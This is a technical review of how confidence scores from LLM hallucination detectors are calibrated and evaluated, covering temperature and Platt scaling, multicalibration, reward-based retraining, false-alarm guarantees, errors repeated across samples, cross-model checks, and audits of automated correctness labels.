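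No confidence measure was best in every case. After tuning on Natural Questions, the likelihood measure's calibration error was about half that of the agreement rate for Qwen (0.084 versus 0.155) but larger for Llama (0.087 versus 0.057).

All these errors may understate overconfidence, because Lamb and colleagues drew up to four answers from the most confident class and counted the class as right if any of them matched the reference answer.

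### A probable mix-up of the fixed temperatures

The results for the two fixed temperatures are hard to reconcile with the tuned ones. Samples agree more at lower temperatures, and the tuned temperature for Llama on Natural Questions was 2.0, so 0.5 should have produced more overconfidence than 1.0. But the table reports a lower error at 0.5 (0.158) than at 1.0 (0.356).

The two labels are probably swapped, and Ministral's results on TriviaQA are further evidence of this. Tuning settled on a temperature of exactly 1.00 for five of the seven measures, and in four of those five cases the calibration error is within 0.001 of the figure labelled 0.5.

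The size of the benefit from tuning depends on whether the labels are swapped. Averaged over the nine rows, tuning reduces the error to 0.075, from 0.219 if the labels are right or from 0.115 if they are swapped. If they are swapped, tuning still helps a detector that samples at temperature 1, though by much less than the paper suggests, and detectors that sample at 0.5 have the worst results.

### Why one number did better than many

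Lamb and colleagues give two reasons why a single temperature works well. First, it never changes which token is most probable at a given step, whereas Platt scaling can suppress a word crucial to the meaning. Second, adaptive scaling has millions of parameters, which can end up fitting punctuation and filler words because these are far more common than the words that carry the answer.

The evidence on adaptive scaling partly fits the second reason. Adaptive scaling often had a training loss close to zero, lower than that of the single temperature, yet it was worse calibrated on the test questions, which looks like overfitting. However, Lamb and colleagues do not break the loss down by token, so the role of filler words remains a guess.

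Platt scaling may have failed because it was barely trained. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used for the single temperature, and in all six rows for Llama and Qwen its error is within 0.01 of the error in the column labelled 0.5. If that column is really temperature 1.0, which leaves the model unadjusted, then Platt scaling had hardly changed anything, and its results are not evidence that flexibility does harm.

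A single temperature preserves the ranking of tokens by probability at each step, but it can still change which complete answer, and which meaning, is most probable. The argument about token order is therefore also weaker than it seems.

### Converting a finished score into a probability

The other option is to correct the finished score. Suppose someone has labelled 1,000 answers and grouped them by the semantic entropy of ten samples. The rescaled entropy is again 1 − H/ln 10, where H is the semantic entropy.

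| Entropy | Class sizes | Answers | Share right | Rescaled entropy | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.33 | 9, 1 | 150 | 56% | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | 7, 2, 1 | 150 | 64% | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1.61 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 300 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Read as a probability, the rescaled entropy has an ECE of 0.13 on these answers.

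Platt scaling of a single score fits an S-shaped curve:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bH)))

where H is the entropy. The best fit here is a = 1.24 and b = −1.28. With only two numbers to estimate, the method needs few labels, but it goes wrong where the data don't follow the curve. At an entropy of 0.33 it gives 0.69, although only 56% of those answers are right.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of being right never rises as entropy rises. It starts from the observed share of right answers in each group and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are in the wrong order. The groups at 0.33 and 0.80 violate the assumption, so both get their combined share, 180 out of 300, or 0.60.

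Histogram binning uses the observed share in each bin as the probability. It assumes nothing about how probability varies with entropy, so it reproduces noise. Here it gives more confidence to answers with an entropy of 0.80 than to those with 0.33, but with 150 answers in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Its ECE is zero by construction on these 1,000 answers because they were used to fit it, so a correction has to be tested on other answers.

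All three methods give unanimous answers a probability of being right of about 0.80 instead of 1.00. None of them can separate the 320 right answers in that group from the 80 wrong ones, because all 400 have the same entropy.

### Calibration within groups of questions

A corrected score may still be right only on average, like the 0.7 in the earlier example of medical and geography answers. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to match the observed frequencies within each group of questions as well as overall. The groups may overlap, so a medical question that needs arithmetic can belong to two groups.

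In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) grouped questions by clustering similar ones or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether it involves mathematics. Their basic algorithm extends histogram binning. It finds the combination of group and score with the largest error, weighted by the number of answers, and shifts those scores to match the observed share of right answers. It repeats this until the remaining errors are small. Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, but the process provably ends after a limited number of rounds.

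The algorithm overfits when groups are small. An improved version therefore corrects larger ranges of scores at once, uses a Platt-like curve instead of a constant shift, and stops when the Brier score on held-out answers stops falling.

The main experiments used the probability a model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, rather than a score based on repeated answers. Across 16 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, the squared calibration error within a subject averaged 0.091 before correction and 0.023 after the improved algorithm. A Platt-like correction, which fits a curve with two parameters and ignored the groups, reached 0.027. Grouping helped in every subject, but most of the improvement came from the two-parameter curve.

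A team that included Detommaso soon applied multicalibration to repeated answers. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, designed a system for production use that scores an answer, calibrates the score within clusters of similar questions and answers, and then applies a threshold. They tested three scores based on ten extra samples from Mistral 7B on TriviaQA:

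| Score | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.150 | 0.143 |
| Pairwise similarity | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| One prompt asking whether the answer agrees with the samples | 0.270 | 0.164 |

SelfCheckGPT and pairwise similarity differed widely before calibration and were almost equal after it, so most of the difference between them was in scale. Calibration hardly changed SelfCheckGPT's verdicts, which were right 80% of the time before and after. Combining all ten of the study's scores, including seven that need no extra samples, lowered the Brier score to 0.111. This is a much larger improvement than calibration alone gave SelfCheckGPT, because the other scores add information that agreement between answers lacks.

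Valentin and colleagues say that their approach needs only a small amount of labelled data, but they fitted the calibration on 80% of each dataset, or about 14,000 answers for TriviaQA. They did not test a version without groups, so the benefit of multicalibration over simpler methods is unknown for these scores. Calibration also made the best single score slightly worse on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, raising its Brier score from 0.058 to 0.063.

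### Training a model to scatter its wrong answers

Correcting the score can't help when right and wrong answers have the same entropy, but retraining the model might. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers and gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers match each other. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* introduces a method called CSR, which adds a second reward. The model answers each training question eight times. The second reward for a right answer is the share of the other seven answers that match it, and for a wrong answer it is one minus that share.

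Suppose four of the eight answers are right, three repeat the same mistake and one contains a different mistake. If both rewards have equal weight, each right answer gets a total reward of 1 + 3/7, or 1.43. Each repeated mistake gets 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, and the lone mistake gets 1. Training therefore pushes the model to repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones.

This differs from rewarding calibrated probabilities. If an answer is right 70% of the time and matches a share p of the others, the second reward averages 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would instead give its best expected score at p = 0.7.

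Training with this reward also improves accuracy less than training on correctness alone. The weight of the second reward rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Once it exceeds 1, a wrong answer that matches no other can earn up to 1.2, more than the 1 earned by a right answer that matches no other. On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, CSR raised Llama's accuracy from 19% to 27%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. With only the second reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

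In the evaluation, confidence was exp(−H), where H is the semantic entropy of 16 samples. The bridge example would get a confidence of 0.45. On HotpotQA, CSR lowered the ECE of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from 0.26–0.31 to 0.10–0.12, while training on correctness alone left it at 0.25–0.30. CSR also raised discrimination. With Llama, the AUROC was about 0.90 with 8 samples after CSR, compared with 0.74 with 32 samples before it.

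Retraining was not the best way to lower ECE, however. The same experiments included a random forest, a type of classifier, trained on labelled data to turn the similarities between sampled answers into a probability. Averaged over four datasets, the results were:

| Model | CSR, entropy score | No retraining, random forest | CSR, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
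| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

For Llama and Mistral, fitting a classifier to the original model's answers gave a much lower ECE than retraining the model and using its entropy directly. Retraining did improve discrimination, raising the average AUROC with the random forest from 0.75 to 0.79 for Llama, from 0.70 to 0.82 for Qwen and from 0.66 to 0.71 for Mistral.

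*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* also trains a model to give more varied answers. Both approaches require access to the model's weights, so users of most commercial models can't apply them.

### What a guaranteed false-alarm rate promises

A detector's guarantee can also cover its false-alarm rate rather than the probability that a particular answer is a hallucination. Li and colleagues build their detector around this rate. They treat detection as a statistical test in which the null hypothesis is that the model handles the question well.

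The test compares a new question with a calibration set of questions that the model is known to handle well. For a hallucination score such as semantic entropy, it calculates

p-value = (1 + number of calibration questions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration questions)

Suppose 29 of 999 calibration questions have an entropy at least as high as the new question's. The p-value is then 30/1,000, or 0.03. A detector using a single score and a target false-alarm rate of 10% would flag the new question.

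Using several scores gives more chances for a false alarm, so the thresholds must be stricter. With five scores and a 10% target, the detector flags a question if the smallest p-value is below about 0.009, or the second smallest is below 0.018, and so on up to 0.044 for the largest. It therefore flags a question with five p-values of 0.03, but not one with a single p-value of 0.03 and four high ones. A safety margin for chance variation in the calibration set lowers these thresholds further.

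If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below the target with a chosen level of certainty, such as 95%. The required size depends on the target, the certainty, the number of scores and the margin, which is the number the thresholds are divided by. For five scores, a 10% target, 95% certainty and a margin of 1.5, the published condition requires roughly 7,000 questions. A larger margin reduces that number but makes the detector miss more hallucinations.

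A p-value of 0.03 means that only about 3% of well-handled questions score this high, not that the answer is 97% likely to be a hallucination. A false-alarm rate of 10% also doesn't show that a detector is useful, because flagging 10% of all questions at random would achieve the same rate.

A false-alarm guarantee can still hold when a change in the hallucination rate breaks calibration. In the earlier example, 10% of the answers were hallucinations, and only 40% of the flags from a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate were correct. If 40% of the answers were hallucinations, 80% of its flags would be correct. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, but a probability calibrated in the first would be far too low in the second. The guarantee helps an operator predict how often the detector will flag correct answers, but a calibrated probability is more useful to a user deciding whether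 to trust one answer.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a well-handled question. In their experiments, Li and colleagues counted a question as well handled if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers overlapped sufficiently with the reference answer. A question that the model gets right only 17 times out of 20 falls outside the guarantee, so flagging it never counts as a false alarm.

### Does a correction carry over?

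All these corrections assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. Detommaso and colleagues state this limit for multicalibration and add that the method does not protect against questions designed to defeat it. A false-alarm guarantee needs only the questions that the model handles well to keep producing similar scores, even if hallucinations become more common or change in kind.

Lamb and colleagues fitted a new temperature for every dataset and argue that this is normal practice when adapting a model to a task. Their results suggest that it is also necessary. The fitted temperature for Llama's agreement rate was 1.26 on TriviaQA, 1.38 on SQuAD and 2.00 on Natural Questions. They did not test whether a temperature fitted on one dataset works on another.

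The CSR experiments trained only on HotpotQA and also tested calibration on other datasets. The table compares the ECE on HotpotQA with the average ECE over TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of web searches.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.295 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.305 | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.109 |
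| Mistral 7B | 0.256 | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.141 |

ECE fell in all nine combinations of model and new dataset, so some of the benefit carried over. On HotpotQA it fell by 62% to 67% for every model, but on the other datasets the reduction averaged 55% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 15% for Llama, which had less room to improve.

Both studies used English questions and tested each correction only on the model it was made for, so neither measured how the corrections perform in other languages or on later model versions. Results from earlier sections suggest that a correction can be far less accurate on a different model. Agreement between two answers was a much better sign of correctness for Gemini 3 Pro than for Claude Opus 4.5, so a correction fitted to one would be off by about 24 percentage points for the other. Even a new prompt can change the relationship between agreement and correctness,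 as it did when Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason.

Checking an old correction takes far fewer labels than fitting a new one. If 80 of 100 unanimous answers from a new model are right, its true accuracy on such answers is probably within 8 points of 80%, which is precise enough to reveal a 24-point error.

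## Studies of wrong answers repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the unanimous wrong answers that recalibration can't separate from right ones, which they call self-consistent errors. They took a model's default answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong default answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

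In one example from *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked LLaDA, an open model, three times which sport Masahito Noto plays. All three answers were baseball, but the reference answer is football.

### How common repeated errors are

The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model gives a wrong one-token answer with probability 0.9 and a single alternative the rest of the time. The chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is then about 21%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to about 0.988, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to about 83%.

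Tan and colleagues counted the errors that nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, made on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow, but not necessarily a larger share of unanimous answers, because larger models are also right more often.

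Wrong answers repeated in every sample could explain why detectors that compare answers perform worse on stronger models. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested six such detectors on TriviaQA with five samples per question. The best one had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Darshan and colleagues used a looser definition. They drew three samples per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on three question sets. They counted a hallucination when no sample contained the reference answer, and called it high-agreement when at least two of the three samples matched. High-agreement hallucinations made up 59% to 77% of all hallucinations for three of the models and 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream.

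These shares are much higher than the 12% in the pilot test by Li, Dai and Li, partly because two matching samples are weak evidence of a fixed answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer half the time, that answer has a 50% chance of appearing at least twice in three samples. The shares also depend on how answers are grouped. When Darshan and colleagues counted answers as matching only if they entailed each other, rather than if they shared enough words, the high-agreement share fell in all 12 settings, in one case from 65% to 20%. Their examples also include a model that replied three times that it could not determine the answer, which is a refusal rather than a hallucination.

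### How far detectors fall

Tan and colleagues tested each detector on two sets of answers. Both contained right answers and the same number of errors, but the errors were all inconsistent in one set and all self-consistent in the other. The table gives the AUROC averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
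| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The model judges whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition of self-consistent errors. The samples for these errors agree, so their entropy is near zero, while a few right answers vary between samples. The score therefore ranks right answers as slightly more likely to be wrong than these errors. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors resemble right answers in other ways too.

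Darshan and colleagues examined this circularity. Plain disagreement had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 for low-agreement errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for high-agreement ones. When they kept the same two groups of errors but scored the answers by how much the wording or meaning of the full responses varied, the gap between the groups shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 settings.

That test still compares samples with each other. A stricter test used LLaDA and Dream, diffusion models that start from masked text and fill in the words over many steps. Its classifier used only the timing and confidence of those steps within single samples. High-agreement errors were again harder to detect. For LLaDA, the AUROC was about 0.1 lower for these errors on each question set. For Dream, the difference was statistically clear on only one of the three sets. The AUROC for high-agreement errors was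 0.60 to 0.79, still above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Calibrated scores that can't separate right from wrong

Suppose a model gives the same answer in every sample for each of 100 questions, and 85 of those answers are right. A detector that scores each answer 0.85 is perfectly calibrated on them. But they all have the same agreement rate, so any threshold on agreement either passes all 100 or withholds all 100. A hospital that can accept errors in only 5% of passed answers would have to withhold them all, including the 85 right ones.

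Repeated errors limit discrimination, and with it the resolution part of the Brier score, but they don't necessarily harm calibration. They harm it when a detector treats unanimity as certainty. If 85% of unanimous answers are correct, for example, the raw agreement rate of 1.0 is 15 points too high. They also harm it when the share of unanimous answers that are wrong changes after a correction has been fitted to the detector's scores.

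The share of unanimous answers that are wrong can vary widely, even within one subject. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions on which all eight candidate answers agreed. The unanimous answer was wrong on 13.4% of these questions in MedQA, 17.7% in the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% in MedMCQA and 79.0% in MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. A correction fitted on MedQA would give unanimous answers a score of 0.87, which would be about 4 points too high on the MMLU-Pro questions, 9 on MedMCQA and 66 on MedXpertQA.

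*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) formally sets out that wrong samples can reach high agreement only if many of them give the same answer. If wrong samples were always split evenly among three answers, no wrong answer could receive more than a third of all samples, so any answer with a larger share would be correct. In practice, wrong samples are rarely split so evenly. When the most common answer to a question was wrong, it typically accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of the wrong samples.

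### Errors that change with the prompt

A model may repeat an answer only because every sample comes from the same prompt. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested this with 16 older open models on eight benchmarks, mostly by shuffling the answer options or the solved examples in the prompt. They call an error "prompt-agnostic" if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice at least 80% of the time. They treat answers that change more often as random, even when the answer to the standard prompt is right.

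Accuracy hardly changed between versions of the prompt, but individual answers did. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct each answered about 35% of questions correctly. Llama 2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31%. Most errors on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions were persistent, whereas Med-HALT had many more random errors.

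Ganesh and colleagues compared the average scores of four detectors on three benchmarks, for a total of 12 tests. The scores differed significantly between persistent and prompt-dependent answers in 11 tests, and between right and wrong answers in six. The detectors thus followed consistency more closely than correctness, but those six differences make the paper's conclusion that they detect consistency rather than correctness too strong.

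Varying the prompt can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses, but recent models still repeat many errors when the prompt varies. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each question eight times. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol chose the same answer every time on 80.9% of the questions, and 78.5% of those answers were right, so it gave the same wrong answer eight times on about 17% of all questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model were unanimous less often, and their unanimous answers were right 79% to 81% of the time.

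### Checking with a second model

When a model gives the same answer in every sample, a second model can help separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppose 85 of 100 such answers are right, and the second model gives the same answer in 80 of the 85 right cases and 5 of the 15 wrong ones. Then 94% of the answers both models agree on are right, compared with 33% of the rest. If the second model instead shares 12 of the 15 mistakes, the figures are 87% and 63%, and the check is far less useful.

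Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a classifier on the second model's internal states. Combining this classifier with one trained on the first model's own states raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 with training on the other question set.

The size of the second model mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the AUROC was 0.83 without a second model, 0.84 or 0.85 with a small one and 0.87 or 0.88 with a large one. In each size class, a Llama model raised the AUROC about 0.01 more than a Qwen model did. With a large second model, the AUROC was almost as high when the classifier did not use Qwen2.5-7B's own states. The method could therefore check commercial models whose internal states are unavailable, although training the classifier still requires labeled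 answers.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, need no labels. Their score measures how improbable the second model finds the first model's answer:

score = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(token))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the probability that the second model assigns to each token. In their example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. It can also do worse than that entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B checked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's TriviaQA answers, with background text supplied, the AUROC was 0.69 against 0.80.

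This check takes little compute because the second model only reads the answer. Gorbett and Jana report that semantic entropy and comparing the two models' answers rank errors better, but need 10 to 100 times more compute per question. They did not test repeated errors separately. The check's score has no upper limit, so it is not a probability and would need recalibration.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) adds answers sampled from a second model, but to save money it does so only when the agreement among the first model's answers leaves the verdict uncertain. If the system treats unanimous answers as certain, it will never check errors that the first model repeats in every sample.

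### Models that share mistakes

The main objection to using a second model is that models trained on similar text make similar mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, but other studies report much more overlap.

- In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. Random pairing of their answers would give 26% to 27%.
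- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

These results are compatible with the 9.6% because they count only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also included questions that the Llama model answered correctly or inconsistently. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so models can pick the same one by chance. Still, Ding found on GPQA that confident errors coincided across model providers more often than chance would predict.

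Choosing a second model from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, both would accept 4% if their errors were independent. For one type of classifier on the models' internal states, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families, which would raise this to 9.8%, and 0.26 across families, which would raise it to 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but the second model accepted only 10% of false claims, both would accept 6.3%, so choosing a more accurate second model can help more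 than choosing one from a different family.

The measured benefit of mixing model families was even smaller. With that type of classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% for models from the same family to 8.9% for models from different families.

A second model also helps little when no model can know the answer. Chauhan asked three models 500 unanswerable questions, and they invented an answer 88% to 93% of the time. No detector, including judging models from other companies, had an AUROC above 0.59. Chauhan attributes this to the models confidently repeating their inventions. The evidence that GPT-4o and Gemini repeated their inventions is weak, because the agreement score used to classify their answers was the same for every question.

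### Signals inside the model

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for signs that a model has memorised a mistake. They hypothesise that a fact learned from many contexts is robust to small changes in the model's weights, while a memorised error is not. Their method adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question. It then compares the gradients with and without noise, meaning the directions in which the weights would have to change to make the answer more probable. The score is

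S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

where g is the gradient without noise and g′ the gradient with it. A high score suggests an error.

The method was tested on questions for which five samples largely agreed. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 across two Llama models and three question sets, the highest of any method in all six cases. Its lead was about 0.12 on SQuAD but at most 0.03 on the other two sets. Discrete semantic entropy reached 0.76 in one case. That would be impossible if the samples it used had agreed on every question, so this is not a pure test of self-consistent errors.

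The comparison also depends on how answers are judged correct. On unfiltered questions, the gradient score ranked first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when answers were judged by semantic similarity. When they were judged by word overlap, it ranked first in only six, none of them on SQuAD. Its large lead on SQuAD in the main test may therefore depend on the use of semantic similarity.

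Liew and colleagues note that their method needs access to the model's weights and extra computation, and works best when the answer is a name or another single entity. It may also flag rare facts that the model has memorised correctly. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, trained classifiers on one model's internal states and tested them on another model, where the AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.52. A new model therefore usually needs a new classifier and new labels, unless the method is designed to transfer.

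### Retrieved evidence

Outside evidence doesn't depend on what the model has memorised. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) calls comparison with such evidence the most direct way to detect errors that come from wrong knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.53 on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions about scientists, and that access to the scientists' full profiles made the errors much easier to find.

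*Unanimously Wrong* measured how often retrieved counter-evidence changes a unanimous answer. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original answer was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. Telling the model to argue against its answer without retrieved evidence changed none of 746 unanimous answers, so the evidence caused the changes.

Rates in the middle of these ranges would flag about three of the 15 errors and three or four of the 85 right answers among the 100 unanimous answers. About 87% of the remaining answers would be right, instead of 85%. Retrieval can also make answers less stable. Ganesh and colleagues found that adding Wikipedia passages made more answers persistently right, but turned some persistent errors into prompt-dependent ones, because reworded questions retrieved different passages. A detector that compares answers across several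 wordings might then catch errors that were previously unanimous.

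## Audits of the labels used to score detectors

A calibration test requires each answer to be labelled as a hallucination or not. A test can involve thousands of answers, so people rarely label them by hand. Most studies use software that compares each answer with the dataset's reference answer. Several teams have checked such labels against human judgements, and some of the errors they found are large enough to make a well-calibrated detector look badly calibrated.

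### How software labels an answer

The oldest rules count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, not necessarily side by side. Its length divided by the length of the answer is the precision, P. Its length divided by the length of the reference is the recall, R. The score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and an answer whose score falls below a threshold counts as a hallucination.

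*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of F1 mislabeling answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a twelve-word sentence that named the author and ended with the correct year. The reference is just "1813", so only one word matches and the F1 is 0.15. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model replied "23 episodes", but the reference is "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the F1 is 0.50. At a threshold of 0.3, the correct answer is labeled a hallucination and the wrong one is labeled correct.

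The threshold varies across recent studies. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules they used. Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, Farquhar and colleagues used a similar word-overlap score with a threshold of 0.3, and others tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0.

An entailment model instead tests whether the reference implies the answer. A judging model is a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer and judges whether the answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judging model for sentence-length answers.

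Label sources also differ in how they treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination, while other benchmarks count it as harmless or leave it out. In one of their tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered 18% of SQuAD questions correctly and refused 22%. Its hallucination rate is 82% if refusals count as hallucinations, about 76% if they are left out, and 59% if they count as harmless.

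### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Even a judging model that makes no mistakes can apply the wrong definition. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two:

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim that contradicts the reference, or any specific claim that is false.

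Suppose the question is what colour the sky is on a clear day, and the reference is "blue". "Green" is a hallucination under both definitions. "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" is a hallucination only under the first, because the reference doesn't mention cerulean. An answer with a false detail is a hallucination under both definitions, even if the main answer is correct. An example is "Paris, founded in 1887" in response to a question that asks only for the capital of France.

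Faithfulness is often the right definition for summaries and answers based on supplied documents. The source should contain everything those answers need, but a reference such as "1813" is not meant to include everything that is true.

### An audit of 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues measured the effect of labelling answers by one definition when the benchmark is meant to use the other. They took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA and had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources such as Wikipedia when the reference didn't settle a claim. By these labels, 44.7% of Llama's answers were hallucinations, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's.

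They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A second person labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first labeller on 271, or 90%. Chance would produce about 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.81.

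Seven judging models then labelled the same answers. One prompt asked them to judge faithfulness. It defined a hallucination as any claim the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and it forbade outside knowledge. Another prompt asked them to judge factual correctness and not to count a detail as an error just because the reference omits it.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 243 of Llama's 300 answers as hallucinations, while the human labelled 134. The two agreed on 63% of answers, but chance would give 47%, so kappa was only 0.31. With the factual-correctness prompt, agreement rose to 89% and kappa to 0.78. The table gives averages over the three models that wrote the answers. Its last two columns show how much higher the judge's hallucination rate was than the human's, in percentage points.

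| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | Excess rate, faithfulness prompt | Excess rate, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | +42 | +3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | +27 | −1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | +14 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | +5 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | +13 | −9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | +26 | −3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | +12 | −26 |

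GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two strongest judges, but they applied the faithfulness prompt very differently. GPT-5.4 followed it almost literally and rejected 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, while Claude apparently accepted true additions despite the instruction. With the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B missed many errors, including 117 of the 153 in Mistral's answers.

The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt for GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.71 with the short factual prompt and 0.74 with the structured one, compared with 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the structured one. The definition therefore affected kappa far more than the layout did. A third main prompt,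 which added rules for special cases, did not consistently improve the results.

Another experiment removed the added details from answers and had the answers judged again for faithfulness. The share of good answers that the judge wrongly rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so true additions had caused many of these errors.

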